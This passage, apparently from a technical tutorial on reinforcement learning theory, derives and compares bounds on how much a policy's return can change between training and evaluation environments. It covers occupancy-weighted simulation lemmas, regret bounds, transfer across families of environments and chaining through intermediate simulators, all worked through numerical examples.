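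As δ shrinks, the factor approaches 1. The classical bound is the tangent to Lobel and Parr's curve at δ = 0, so no bound of the form "constant times δ" with a smaller constant can be valid for all small δ. The sharper formula helps little when only a small loss is tolerable. To keep the loss below 5 out of 100, the classical bound requires δ to be at most 0.00051, and Lobel and Parr's allows 0.00053. For a permitted loss of 50, the limits are 0.0051 and 0.0101.

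Dann and colleagues cite Lobel and Parr as showing that the dependence on horizon and error in such bounds is "structurally tight". They conclude that progress has to come from changing how simulators learn, not from sharper analysis. The two-state example supports this conclusion for small kernel distances, as long as the analysis uses only δ and γ. For larger distances, Lobel and Parr's result is evidence against it, because their sharper analysis made an uninformative bound informative.

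The limits hold for every policy at once because the condition on the kernels covers every action, so they can be used to compare policies. Moving Q's best policy to P lowers its return by at most the bound, B. P's best policy does at least as well in P, and moving it to Q lowers its return by at most B. A policy that is optimal in P therefore falls at most 2B short of the best return in Q. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 18.0 at δ = 0.001. At δ = 0.01, the limit rises to 99.5, which guarantees almost nothing.

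### A fixed number of steps

Many tasks run for a fixed number of steps H without discounting, so that the largest possible return is H. The same arguments apply with sums that stop after H steps, even if the policy depends on the step number. The classical bound becomes δH(H−1)/2, and Lobel and Parr's becomes

H − (1 − (1−δ)^H) / δ.

| Steps H | Classical bound, δ = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound, δ = 0.01 |
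|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The square of the horizon in the classical form corresponds to the (1−γ)² in the discounted one. When rewards are equal, multiplying the bound in Kakade and colleagues' lemma by the number of steps gives a bound on total return of 2δH², about four times the classical bound here. A factor of 2 comes from the L1 convention described above. The other factor of about 2 arises because their proof bounds the drift at every step by the drift accumulated by the last step.

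When a task's only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the return is the success rate. After T transitions, the success rates in two environments can differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)^T. For the five-step corridor with δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.049. Raising the probability of slipping from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the success rate by 0.047, so the bound is nearly exact here. For an agent that makes ten calls to the web service, with a distance of 0.2 between simulator and live use, the bound is 0.89. If the agent always succeeds in the simulator, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 11 per cent in live use.

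### What "tight" means

Lobel and Parr's bound is tight in the sense that some pair of environments attains it for each δ and γ, but the loss for a particular pair may be far below it. When the machine's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the kernel distance is 0.01 and the bound on the loss is 49.75. The return before the change is 50.25, so the bound guarantees a return of at least 0.50, while the actual return is 33.56.

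The discrepancy grows if the machine is already unreliable. A rise in the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.11 also gives a kernel distance of 0.01, so the bound is again 49.75, but the return falls only from 9.17 to 8.41. The loss can be zero, for example if Q moves probability between two states from which the policy earns the same return.

These cases don't contradict the tightness result. A bound that uses only δ and γ must allow for a machine that never breaks in P, because those two numbers don't rule it out. A smaller penalty requires more information, such as the range of the policy's values or how often the policy visits the states where the kernels differ.

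## Which states count: occupancy measures under each policy

The uniform bounds use only the largest distance between the kernels, but a difference at a state-action pair can change a policy's return only if the policy visits that pair.

Suppose the machine has a second button, marked "overhaul", that wrecks the machine in the training environment and makes it unbreakable in the evaluation environment. The environments are otherwise identical. The distance between the kernels at that button is 1, so even Lobel and Parr's bound allows the returns to differ by 99 out of 100. But a policy that never presses the button earns the same return in both environments, and a bound that weights each state-action pair by the time the policy spends there correctly gives a gap of zero.

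### An exact formula for the gap

The Bellman proof of the simulation lemma split the difference between V_P and V_Q into two sums and then replaced each sum by an upper limit. Keeping the sums gives an exact result. Define

g(s,a) = Σ [P(s'|s,a) − Q(s'|s,a)] V_P(s'), summed over next states s'.

This is how much better it is to make one transition under P instead of Q, if the process continues in P afterwards. The Bellman equations then give

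V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ × the average over actions of { g(s,a) + Σ Q(s'|s,a) [V_P(s') − V_Q(s')] }.

The last sum is the difference in value one step later, averaged over the next states that Q produces. The same formula applies to that difference, and to the one after it. Each substitution adds the value of g at the next step of a run in Q, discounted by one more factor of γ, and the remainder shrinks to zero. The difference in return is therefore the sum of γ^(t+1) times the expected g at step t. In terms of the occupancy measure,

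J_P(π) − J_Q(π) = γ/(1−γ) × the average of g(s,a) under d_Q^π.

Exchanging the roles of P and Q gives the mirror image:

J_P(π) − J_Q(π) = γ/(1−γ) × the average of Σ [P(s'|s,a) − Q(s'|s,a)] V_Q(s') under d_P^π.

Some papers, including *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), call this identity the simulation lemma, rather than the inequality. That paper writes the one-step term as an advantage, which is how much higher the next state's expected value is under one kernel than under the other.

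For the machine with failure probability 0.01 in P and 0.02 in Q, g is 0 in the broken state and 0.01 × 50.25 = 0.5025 in the working state. In Q, the machine spends a discounted share of 0.3356 of the time working. The formula gives 99 × 0.3356 × 0.5025 = 16.69, the true gap. The mirror image gives 99 × 0.5025 × 0.01 × 33.56, also 16.69.

Each version takes the visited states from one environment and the values from the other. Taking both from the same environment gives a wrong answer. For the machine, the result is 25.0 with both from training and 11.1 with both from evaluation. Subtracting 11.1 from the certificate of 50.25 would give a guaranteed return of 39.1, but the machine's actual return is only 33.56.

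### The average distance in place of the largest

As in the Bellman proof, the one-step term is at most the total variation distance times the range of the values, here 1/(1−γ). Putting this limit into the identity gives the occupancy-weighted bound:

|J_P(π) − J_Q(π)| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × the average of TV(P(·|s,a), Q(·|s,a)) under d_P^π or d_Q^π.

This bound has the same form as the classical bound, but replaces δ with the average distance over visited state-action pairs. Because the identity has two versions, the bound can be computed with either environment's occupancy measure, and an evaluator who has both measures can use the smaller of the two bounds.

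| Occupancy taken from | Share of time working | Average distance | Bound, values from 0 to 100 | Actual range of the other environment's values | Bound with that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (0.01) | 0.5025 | 0.005025 | 49.75 | 33.56 | 16.69 |
| Evaluation (0.02) | 0.3356 | 0.003356 | 33.22 | 50.25 | 16.69 |

The classical bound for this pair was 99. Weighting by the training occupancy roughly halves it, to 49.75, because the machine is broken for about half the discounted time and the kernels agree once it is broken. This equals Lobel and Parr's uniform bound only because the training failure probability equals the distance between the kernels. If the failure probability rises from 0.10 in training to 0.11 in evaluation, the uniform bound is still 49.75, but the training-weighted bound falls to 9.08. If it rises from 0 to 0.01, the training-weighted bound is 99, larger than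 the uniform bound, because the training machine always works and so the average distance equals the largest one.

The last column shows how much further the bound tightens when it takes the values into account. The machine has only two states, so the range captures everything that matters about the values and the bound becomes exact. In larger problems, a bound that uses the range can still be loose. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static may be far from the real environment in total variation at every state the policy visits, so weighting by occupancy does not help. The exact identity gives a gap of zero, since the static has no effect on value.

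### What training runs are enough for

The training occupancy is more useful in practice, because someone who can run the policy in the evaluation environment to measure d_Q^π can also add up the rewards there and has little need for a bound. To use the training occupancy, an evaluator runs the policy in the simulator and averages the distance between the kernels over the state-action pairs visited, with weight γ^t at step t. This requires knowing the evaluation kernel only at those pairs.

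In the evaluation environment, the policy may reach states it never visited in training. For example, a robot might start at a junction. In training, it always enters corridor A, where it earns 1 per step forever. Corridor B would earn it just as much, but the robot never goes there. In the evaluation environment, the robot slips into corridor B with probability 0.1, and B now leads straight into a pit, where the robot earns nothing.

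The robot's return falls from 100 to 90.20, a loss of 9.80. Each training run visits the junction once, at the first step, so the junction has an occupancy of 0.01. The kernels differ by 0.1 at the junction and are identical everywhere else on the robot's training route, so the average distance is 0.001 and the bound is 9900 × 0.001 = 9.9. The bound holds even though the evaluator knows nothing about the pit.

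The bound holds because, in the earlier argument with two copies of the agent, the copies always first separate at a pair on the training route. It treats everything the robot could have earned afterwards as lost, so it holds whatever corridor B contains. By contrast, an estimate that uses training values as well as training runs would give a loss of zero, since both corridors have the same value in training.

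The training occupancy gives the better bound here. The evaluation occupancy includes some time in corridor B, where the distance is 1, and gives a bound of 19.7.

A small batch of training runs may miss a state-action pair that contributes substantially to the bound. At γ = 0.99, a pair where the policy spends one ten-thousandth of its discounted time can add as much as 0.99 to the bound.

The choice of environment also helps when the training data come from several places. *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that has a lot of data from a source environment but very little from its target, and fills the shortage with generated transitions. Its bound averages over the states the policy visits in the resulting mixture, so it does not need the policy's occupancy in the target. The penalty is λ times the difference between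 source and target dynamics plus (1−λ) times the generator's error, where λ is the weight on source transitions.

### How far the visited states shift

The occupancies in the two environments cannot be far apart if the kernels are close wherever the policy goes. Let Ē be the average distance between the kernels under d_P^π. Then

TV(d_P^π, d_Q^π) ≤ γ/(1−γ) × Ē.

The proof starts from a balance equation. With μ(s') the probability of starting in state s', the share of time the policy spends there is

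d_P(s') = (1−γ) μ(s') + γ Σ d_P(s,a) P(s'|s,a).

Writing the same equation for Q and subtracting it removes the starting distribution and leaves

d_P(s') − d_Q(s') = γ Σ d_P(s,a) [P(s'|s,a) − Q(s'|s,a)] + γ Σ [d_P(s,a) − d_Q(s,a)] Q(s'|s,a).

Half the sum of absolute values over all s' gives the distance D between the two occupancies. The sum containing P − Q contributes at most γĒ. The other sum passes two occupancies through the same kernel, which cannot move them further apart, so it contributes at most γD. Hence D ≤ γĒ + γD, which rearranges to the lemma. The distance is the same for states and for state-action pairs because the policy chooses actions the same way in both environments.

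Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, prove the lemma the same way, except that they estimate the P − Q sum using the largest kernel distance instead of Ē. By symmetry, the lemma also holds with the average taken under d_Q^π.

For the machine, the occupancies differ by 0.5025 − 0.3356 = 0.1669. The lemma bounds this difference by 0.4975 with the training average and 0.3322 with the evaluation average. The lemma also gives a second proof of the occupancy-weighted bound, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two returns therefore differ by at most the distance between the occupancies divided by 1−γ. This last step is exact for the machine, where the true gap is 0.1669 × 100, so the bound exceeds the true gap only because of the lemma.

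*A Doeblin-Anchored Contrastive Chart for Learning Markov Transition Kernels* (2026) gives a version for individual steps. After m steps, the distance between the two state distributions is at most the sum of the expected kernel distances over those steps, with expectations taken over the process in one environment. Discounting this bound and summing over m gives the occupancy lemma again.

The same sum limits the change in the probability of any event that depends on the whole run, such as an agent deleting a file at some point. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, but on average only two go to the web service whose behaviour shifts by 0.2, and the other calls work as before. The probability of any such event changes by at most 0.4, compared with the limit of 0.89 from treating all ten calls as shifted.

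The lemma is also used in training. In *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025) want a policy that copies an expert and still works when the dynamics change. Because they have demonstrations from only one environment and cannot sample from the other kernels, they use the lemma to protect the policy against every occupancy within a certain distance of the expert's. Their occupancies include the next state as well as the state and action, so the final transition can also differ. This raises the bound on this distance from γρ/(1−γ) to ρ/(1−γ) when the kernels are at most ρ apart.

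This can be very pessimistic. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) gives two methods. The simpler one allows any state occupancy within the limit, including some that, as the paper points out, could not arise under any real kernel. For the machine that never breaks in the nominal environment, with ρ = 0.01, the limit is 0.99. This admits an occupancy with only 0.01 of the time spent working, for a return of 1, while the true robust value is 50.25. The second method also requires the occupancy to satisfy the balance equation, which excludes impossible occupancies. The result for this machine is no better, however, if the limit stays at the value in the lemma, because the occupancy of a machine that always breaks after its first step satisfies the balance equation and is still within the limit.

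### Comparing two policies

The bounds so far compare one policy across both environments, but an operator may also want to know whether an improvement measured in training will survive. If a new policy beats an old one by some margin in P, its margin in Q is at least that margin minus the most the new policy could lose and the most the old policy could gain. Hossain and colleagues state this for an approved policy that cannot be retrained, only adjusted as it runs. Their version subtracts the uniform penalty twice. The occupancy-weighted version instead subtracts a separate penalty for each policy, based on the state-action pairs that policy visits. Since both policies are available, training runs are enough to estimate both penalties.

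A harder comparison is with the best policy for the evaluation environment. Call that policy π* and the trained one π̂. The regret of π̂ is the return it gives up by not being π*. Adding and subtracting the returns in P splits it into three terms:

J_Q(π*) − J_Q(π̂) = [J_Q(π*) − J_P(π*)] + [J_P(π*) − J_P(π̂)] + [J_P(π̂) − J_Q(π̂)].

The middle term compares the two policies in training. It is zero or negative if π̂ is optimal there, and at most ε if π̂ is within ε of optimal. The other two terms each involve one policy in two environments, so the weighted bound applies:

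regret ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × [Ē(π*) + Ē(π̂)] + ε,

where Ē(π) is the average distance between the kernels over the pairs that π visits, in either environment.

The machine's slow setting returned 40 in every environment, which makes the bound easy to test. The policy trained at a failure probability of 0.01 runs at full speed, and its regret at 0.02 is the 6.44 calculated earlier, the sum of the three terms 0, −10.25 and 16.69. With the evaluation occupancy, the bound is 33.2, because the slow setting contributes nothing and the negative middle term is dropped. Keeping the middle term would lower the bound to 23.0. The uniform argument gave 99.5.

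This calculation depended on knowing π*, which is usually unknown, and the trained policy's own runs may not reveal it. The overhaul button is an example. A policy that learned in training to avoid the button transfers without loss, earning 50.25 in both environments at a failure probability of 0.01. But the best policy in the evaluation environment presses the button at once and earns 100 (if the press itself earns the usual 1). The whole regret of 49.75 comes from a state-action pair the trained policy never visits.

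*A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) uses a similar construction to prove a lower bound for learning from a mixture of source and target data. The source and target kernels differ only at one state-action pair, which the target's optimal policy uses. Certifying the return of a policy that avoids this pair does not require accounting for the difference, but guaranteeing that the policy is near-optimal does.

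One way around the problem is to assume that the data cover every relevant policy. Dann and colleagues assume that no policy of interest visits any pair more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. Each policy's average distance is then at most κ times the average over the data. Learning theory can bound the average over the data. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024), for example, bounds a learned model's average error under the policy that collected the data. But κ may be very large. If a pair makes up one-thousandth of the data and some policy would spend half its time there, κ is at least 500. If the pair never appears in the data, there is no guarantee.

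### Searching for the policy with the largest error

Another way to deal with an unknown best policy is to look for the policy whose performance would suffer most. Marc Rigter, Minqi Jiang and Ingmar Posner do this in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*. Their agent first explores a family of environments without any reward and learns a world model, a neural network that serves as a simulator, from this experience. It is given a task only afterwards, and trains a policy for it entirely inside the world model. The world model therefore corresponds to P, and each real environment to Q.

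Their main proposition is the regret bound above with ε = 0 and a constant twice as large. It takes both averages inside the world model, where runs require only computing time. It assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy inside the world model for any task, and that the model's internal state retains everything relevant from past observations.

During exploration neither π* nor π̂ is available, because both depend on a reward the agent has not seen. Rigter and colleagues therefore define an exploration policy as the one with the largest average model error. By definition, neither π* nor π̂ can have a larger average, whatever the task turns out to be. Substituting it for both gives, with the sharper constant,

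regret ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × Ē(exploration policy), for every reward function.

Finding this policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the model's error as the reward. Dann and colleagues later proved a related result for runs under the real dynamics, using a different distance between kernels. In their continuous-control experiments, collecting data this way reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

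Covering every possible task removes most of the benefit of weighting by occupancy if some policy can reach the pair with the largest error and stay there, because that policy's average error approaches the maximum. The required accuracy is also very high. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a regret of at most 5 out of 100 requires an average error of about 0.00025 under the exploration policy. Nobody can measure the true error of a large neural world model that precisely, so the bound is more useful as a reason for choosing certain training data than as a certificate of low regret.

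Rigter and colleagues' algorithm WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness) aims to reduce the world model's largest error over all the environments by collecting more data where the model seems worst. It estimates the error by training several networks to predict the next state and measuring how much they disagree. In one round out of five, on average, it picks an environment at random. In the other rounds, the WAKER-M variant favours environments where the estimated error is largest, and WAKER-R favours those where it is falling fastest. The algorithm then runs the exploration policy in the chosen environment, retrains the world model on the new data, and uses imagined runs to update the error estimates and the exploration policy.

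The tests used camera images from two simulated robots on uneven ground and two block-pushing tasks. Each policy ran in 100 randomly chosen environments. Since measuring regret would require knowing the best possible return, the main measure was the average score on the worst ten runs. The table compares WAKER-M with choosing environments uniformly at random, using Plan2Explore for exploration in both cases.

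| Task | Worst 10 runs, WAKER-M | Worst 10 runs, random choice | All 100 runs, WAKER-M | All 100 runs, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot sorting blocks | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.973 | 0.929 |
| Car sorting blocks | 0.894 | 0.665 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Two-legged robot walking | 818.0 | 748.9 | 909.1 | 900.4 |
| One-legged robot hopping | 342.0 | 278.7 | 483.8 | 491.8 |
| One-legged robot standing | 639.8 | 661.9 | 729.0 | 794.4 |

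WAKER's gains were largest in the worst runs, as expected from a method that targets the largest error, though standing got worse on both measures. The world model's errors on its worst 10 per cent of trajectories were also lower with WAKER, which supports the proposed mechanism. Always training in the most complex environment did badly, scoring 0.041 for the car's worst sorting runs. This also fits the theory, which requires a small error in every environment, not only the hardest.

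The exploration policy mattered more than the choice of environments. When the car explored at random, WAKER-M's score on the worst runs fell from 0.894 to 0.433, below the 0.665 that Plan2Explore scored with randomly chosen environments. Rigter and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation because a policy driven by its own error estimates may not explore more complex environments adequately.

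They also tested environments outside the training range, which the regret bound does not cover. With one more block than in training, the point robot averaged 0.530 with WAKER-M and 0.329 with random choice. On steeper ground, the two-legged robot scored 660.2 with WAKER-M and 602.8 with random choice. On stairs, the one-legged robot did slightly worse with WAKER-M, scoring 398.2 against 403.8 with random choice.

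## From pairs of environments to families, and chaining through intermediate ones

A certificate covers a family T of training environments, but the client wants to know about a family E of evaluation environments. The bounds so far compare only two environments at a time, so to extend the certificate to E, we have to pair each evaluation environment with a training environment.

Let D(P,Q) be the largest total variation distance between two kernels at any state-action pair. Lobel and Parr's bound on the loss of return at distance δ is

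L(δ) = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γδ)).

### The transfer theorem

For each environment Q in E, find the nearest environment in T. The largest of these nearest distances is the directed Hausdorff distance from E to T:

h(E→T) = max over Q in E of min over P in T of D(P,Q).

If a policy has certificate C on T, then

robust value on E ≥ C − L(h(E→T)).

The proof starts with any Q in E and its nearest training environment P. The policy's return in P is at least C, because P belongs to T. Its return in Q is lower by at most L(D(P,Q)), which is at most L(h(E→T)) because L increases with distance. This holds for every Q in E, including the worst one. If T is infinite and has no member nearest to Q, the same bound follows from members whose distances to Q approach the infimum, because L is continuous. If the certificate holds with probability 95 per cent, so does the transferred guarantee, because nothing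 else in the argument is random.

For the machine, the evaluation environment furthest from T has a failure probability of 0.02, and its nearest training environment has one of 0.01, so h(E→T) = 0.01. The theorem therefore guarantees only 0.50, the value already calculated for that pair.

The theorem uses only the lowest return on T. An evaluator who knows the return in each training environment can use the best of many bounds:

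return in Q ≥ max over P in T of [J_P(π) − L(D(P,Q))].

The nearest P does not always give the best bound. For Q = 0.02, the machine that never breaks is twice as far away as the machine that gives 0.50, but its bound of 100 − 66.44 = 33.56 is exact.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, take a maximum of this kind over several source environments. They assume that an unseen target lies within a known distance Γ of every source, and they put an uncertainty set of radius Γ around each source. Every set then contains the target, so each robust value is a lower bound on the target return, and the largest is the tightest of these bounds. With Γ = 0.01 and two source machines that fail with probability 0 and 0.02, the robust values are 50.25 and 25.19. Their average, 37.72, is also a valid bound, but it is looser than the maximum because it includes the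 unreliable machine's lower value.

The theorem also gives a performance guarantee from a finite set of tests. The tests described earlier, at failure probabilities from 0 to 0.008, had a lowest return of 55.80, which is above the true robust value of 50.25. No training machine is more than 0.002 from a tested one, and L(0.002) = 16.53, so the return on every training machine is at least 55.80 − 16.53 = 39.27.

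Closer spacing would improve the guarantee, but the number of tests rises quickly when several parameters vary. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2022) divides the parameter range into blocks and tests one representative of each. It assumes that transition probabilities and rewards change at a limited rate as the parameters change. Reducing the error to ε with d parameters takes on the order of 1/ε^d blocks, so halving the error with four parameters takes about sixteen times as many.

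### Why the direction matters

The distance from T to E can differ greatly from the distance from E to T. Every training machine here is also an evaluation machine, so h(T→E) = 0. Using this in the theorem would give zero penalty and a guaranteed return of 50.25, which is false for the machine that fails with probability 0.02.

The ordinary Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two directed distances. Using it always gives a valid bound, but sometimes a looser one than necessary. If T covered failure probabilities up to 0.02 and E only those up to 0.01, the certificate of 33.56 would carry over to E with no penalty. The ordinary distance would still be 0.01, and subtracting L(0.01) from the certificate would leave a negative number.

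Near-optimality does need both directions. Suppose the trained policy π̂ has a robust value on T within ε of the best possible, and π* is the policy with the best robust value on E. Write R_T and R_E for robust values on the two families. Then

R_E(π̂) ≥ R_T(π̂) − L(h(E→T))
≥ R_T(π*) − ε − L(h(E→T))
≥ R_E(π*) − L(h(T→E)) − ε − L(h(E→T)).

The last step applies the transfer theorem to π* with the two families exchanged, so every training environment must have an evaluation environment near it. If some training environments are much harsher than anything in E, training may produce a policy that is too cautious.

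For example, suppose T contains failure probabilities up to 0.05 and E contains only the machine that never breaks. The slow setting returns 40 in every environment, while full speed returns 16.81 in the worst training environment, so robust training chooses the slow setting. Its certificate of 40 transfers without loss because h(E→T) = 0. But full speed would earn 100 in evaluation, so the trained policy falls 60 short of the best. In the other direction, h(T→E) = 0.05, and L(0.05) = 83.19 exceeds that shortfall.

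*Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) also uses a nearest-member distance to bound regret, for agents that pursue goals from camera images. The bound is the sum of the policy's average disagreement with an optimal policy over the training environments, some terms that depend on the class of policies, and the distance from the target to the closest member of a set built from the training environments. This distance compares the policies' observations rather than the kernels.

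Adding mixtures of its members to T gives more evaluation environments a near neighbour, but when the members are kernels, a policy that succeeds in all of them can still fail in a mixture. Suppose a robot crosses a building in two simulators. In one, the door opens onto a firm ramp. In the other, the door opens onto a lift, and the ramp would collapse if the robot used it. The robot arrives safely in both. In an equal mixture of the two kernels, it reaches the ramp in half its runs and the ramp collapses in half of those, so the robot fails in a quarter of its runs.

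If T is rectangular, mixtures cannot make the worst case worse. T already contains an environment where the door leads to the ramp and the ramp collapses, and an average over such combinations is at least as good as the worst of them.

### Carrying over an average

For average returns, each environment has a weight, and the weights in each family sum to 1. A matching pairs every portion of evaluation weight with an equal portion of training weight. Applying the two-environment bound to each pair and averaging gives

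average return on T − average return on E ≤ average of L(D(P,Q)) over the matched pairs.

Any matching gives a valid bound. Because L is concave, the average of L over the matched pairs is at most L of the average distance. An evaluator who knows only the average matched distance can therefore apply L to it and still get a valid bound.

In the machine example with equal weights, the average return is 69.51 on T and 55.15 on E, a gap of 14.36. We can match each training machine with the evaluation machine that fails twice as often. The distances then range from 0 to 0.01 and average 0.005, and the average bound is 30.49.

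A better matching pairs the half of the evaluation weight at or below 0.01 with identical training machines, at distance zero. It pairs each remaining evaluation machine, at 0.01 + x, with a training machine at 0.01 − x. The average distance is still 0.005, but the bound falls to 22.43 because L is concave, so a few large distances add less to it than many small ones with the same total.

The worst-case gap can be large even when the bound on the average gap is small. If every training machine and 999 in 1,000 evaluation machines fail with probability 0.01, and the remaining evaluation machine fails with probability 0.02, the bound on the average gap is 0.05 but the worst-case gap is 16.69.

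Other measures fall between the average and the worst case. You et al. rank environments by the policy's return and give more weight to the worse ones. One of their weightings is (k+1)(1−x)^k, where x is the share of environments that are at least as bad as the one being weighted. At k = 0 this is the plain average, and as k grows it approaches the worst case. For the machine, k = 1 gives 61.60 on T and 45.31 on E. The gap of 16.29 is between the average gap and the worst-case gap. For uncertain parametric environments, Schnitzer et al. instead discard the 5 or 10 worst sampled environments, which raises the guaranteed level but also increases the stated risk of falling below it.

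If some matching of training and evaluation environments keeps every pair within a distance η, the same penalty, L(η), applies to all these measures. Each evaluation environment's return is at most L(η) below its partner's, so every entry in the ranked list of returns falls by at most L(η). For example, a policy that returns at least C on 95 per cent of the training weight returns at least C − L(η) on at least 95 per cent of the evaluation weight.

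### The distance between two distributions over environments

Some papers instead use the total variation between the two sets of weights. This distance depends only on how often each environment occurs in training and evaluation, not on how similar the environments are. The average returns differ by at most this distance times the range of returns. For the machine, the weights are 0.5 apart, so the bound on the average gap is 50.

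If no environment belongs to both families, the distance is 1 and the bound is 100, the whole range, however similar the environments are. For example, suppose every training machine fails with probability 0.01 and every evaluation machine with probability 0.0101. The actual gap is 0.25, but this bound is still 100. The kernels are 0.0001 apart, and the bound based on that distance is 0.98.

People often train on a finite list of environments and evaluate on a continuous range. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* gives a total-variation bound for changes in how a question is worded, and notes that the distance can be 1 when the training pool is finite and the test distribution is continuous.

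Without information about similarity, however, no better bound is possible. The same paper proves this with a policy that earns the highest reward on every training format and the lowest on an unseen one. It also describes two policies that behave identically on the training formats and so earn the same training reward. On an unseen format, one follows the new instructions and the other keeps answering in an old format. Their test rewards differ by the probability of the unseen format times the range of the reward.

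Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound in which the training environments are a subset of the evaluation environments. Let M be the probability that an environment drawn for evaluation belongs to the training set. Training uses the same relative weights within that subset. Their bound is

average return on E ≥ average return on T − 2 r_max (1−M) / (1−γ),

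where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The penalty is proportional to 1−M, the probability mass of the unseen environments, which is also the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Their factor of 2 allows for negative rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is (1−M)/(1−γ). The evaluation average equals M times the average on T plus (1−M) times the average on the unseen environments. The unseen part cannot be negative, so the evaluation average is at least M times the training average, which improves the bound further. For the machine, M = 0.5.

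| Bound on the average evaluation return | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|
| Xie and Zhang, original constant | −30.5 |
| Same bound for rewards between 0 and 1 | 19.5 |
| M times the training average | 34.8 |
| Kernel distances, each machine matched with one that fails twice as often | 39.0 |
| Kernel distances, shared machines matched with themselves | 47.1 |
| Actual average | 55.15 |

The kernel-based bounds are tighter because the unseen machines, with failure probabilities between 0.01 and 0.02, resemble the training machines. If half the evaluation machines broke at the first step, knowing M would be about as useful as knowing the kernels.

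Xie and Zhang tested their method on eight Procgen games, training on 500 levels per game and evaluating on the full distribution of levels. Since 500 levels are a negligible share of all the levels the generator can produce, M is close to 0 and the penalty is close to its maximum. The penalty is also the same for every policy, so it cannot help to choose between them. Their method, in which two agents learn to withstand each other's disturbances, achieved an average test score of about 5.5, compared with 2.87 for PPO, a standard algorithm. It also raised training performance, the only part of the bound that a learner can influence once the training set is fixed.

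### Chaining through intermediate environments

Sometimes nobody has compared the training and evaluation environments directly, but someone has compared each with a third. A robotics team may know how far its fast simulator is from a detailed one, and how far the detailed one is from the robot. For any intermediate kernel I, the triangle inequality gives

D(P,Q) ≤ D(P,I) + D(I,Q).

It holds because total variation satisfies the triangle inequality at each state-action pair, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima.

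The difference in return also splits up, this time exactly. For a chain of kernels P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ,

J_{P₀} − J_{Pₙ} = [J_{P₀} − J_{P₁}] + [J_{P₁} − J_{P₂}] + … + [J_{Pₙ₋₁} − J_{Pₙ}].

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate return is added once and subtracted once. Each bracket is the difference between the same policy's returns in two neighbouring environments, so the occupancy-weighted bound applies to it, using the occupancy from either environment. In a two-link chain, the middle environment, here the detailed simulator, belongs to both links, so runs in it alone are enough to weight the whole chain.

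Weighting a link by the occupancy of an environment other than the two it connects can give a false result. Suppose the robot at the junction slips into corridor B with probability 0.1 in the intermediate environment, where B is still safe, and the evaluation environment then adds the pit in B. The robot earns 100 in the intermediate environment, as in training. An evaluator who measures that return and then weights the last link by the training runs finds no difference, because those runs never enter corridor B. The actual loss is 9.80, which is exactly what weighting the last link by the evaluation occupancy gives.

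### Add the distances first

Adding the distances δ₁ and δ₂ along a chain and applying the bound once bounds the loss by L(δ₁+δ₂). This is never worse than applying the bound to each link and adding the results, which gives L(δ₁) + L(δ₂).

This follows from concavity. L(0) = 0, and a concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. Between 0 and δ₁+δ₂, this means

L(δ₁) ≥ δ₁/(δ₁+δ₂) × L(δ₁+δ₂) and L(δ₂) ≥ δ₂/(δ₁+δ₂) × L(δ₁+δ₂).

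Adding the two inequalities gives L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) ≥ L(δ₁+δ₂). The same argument works for any number of links. The table divides a total distance of 0.02 into equal links, with γ = 0.99.

| Number of links | Distance per link | Sum of the bounds on the links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 132.4 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 180.2 |
| No limit | Approaches 0 | 198 |

The limit of 198 is the classical bound for the whole distance. That bound is linear in the distance, so it is the same however many links there are. The sharper bound loses its advantage in a long chain because each link starts again with all the probability shared between its two environments, so probability that separated on an earlier link can be counted as lost again.

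The direct distance, if known, can give an even tighter bound. For the machine that alternates between day and night shifts, suppose P has no faults, I has a fault of 0.01 on day shifts only, and Q has the same fault on both shifts. The distances from P to I and from I to Q are each 0.01, which add up to 0.02. But P and Q differ by at most 0.01 at any state-action pair, so the direct distance is only 0.01. It bounds the loss by L(0.01) = 49.75, which is the actual loss. Adding the two distances before applying L gives a bound of 66.44, and adding the two separate bounds gives 99.5.

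Because L is concave, training for the worst case also gives a tighter guarantee of near-optimality in the target. Suppose a training objective never exceeds a policy's target return. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy maximising this objective then falls short of the best target return by at most the objective's largest underestimate of any policy's target return. Let the objective be the robust value over a set of radius Γ around the source, and let the target be in that set. Every kernel in the set is then within 2Γ of the target, so the shortfall is at most L(2Γ). For a policy that is optimal in the source, the bound was 2L(Γ). With Γ = 0.01, the two bounds are 66.4 and 99.5.

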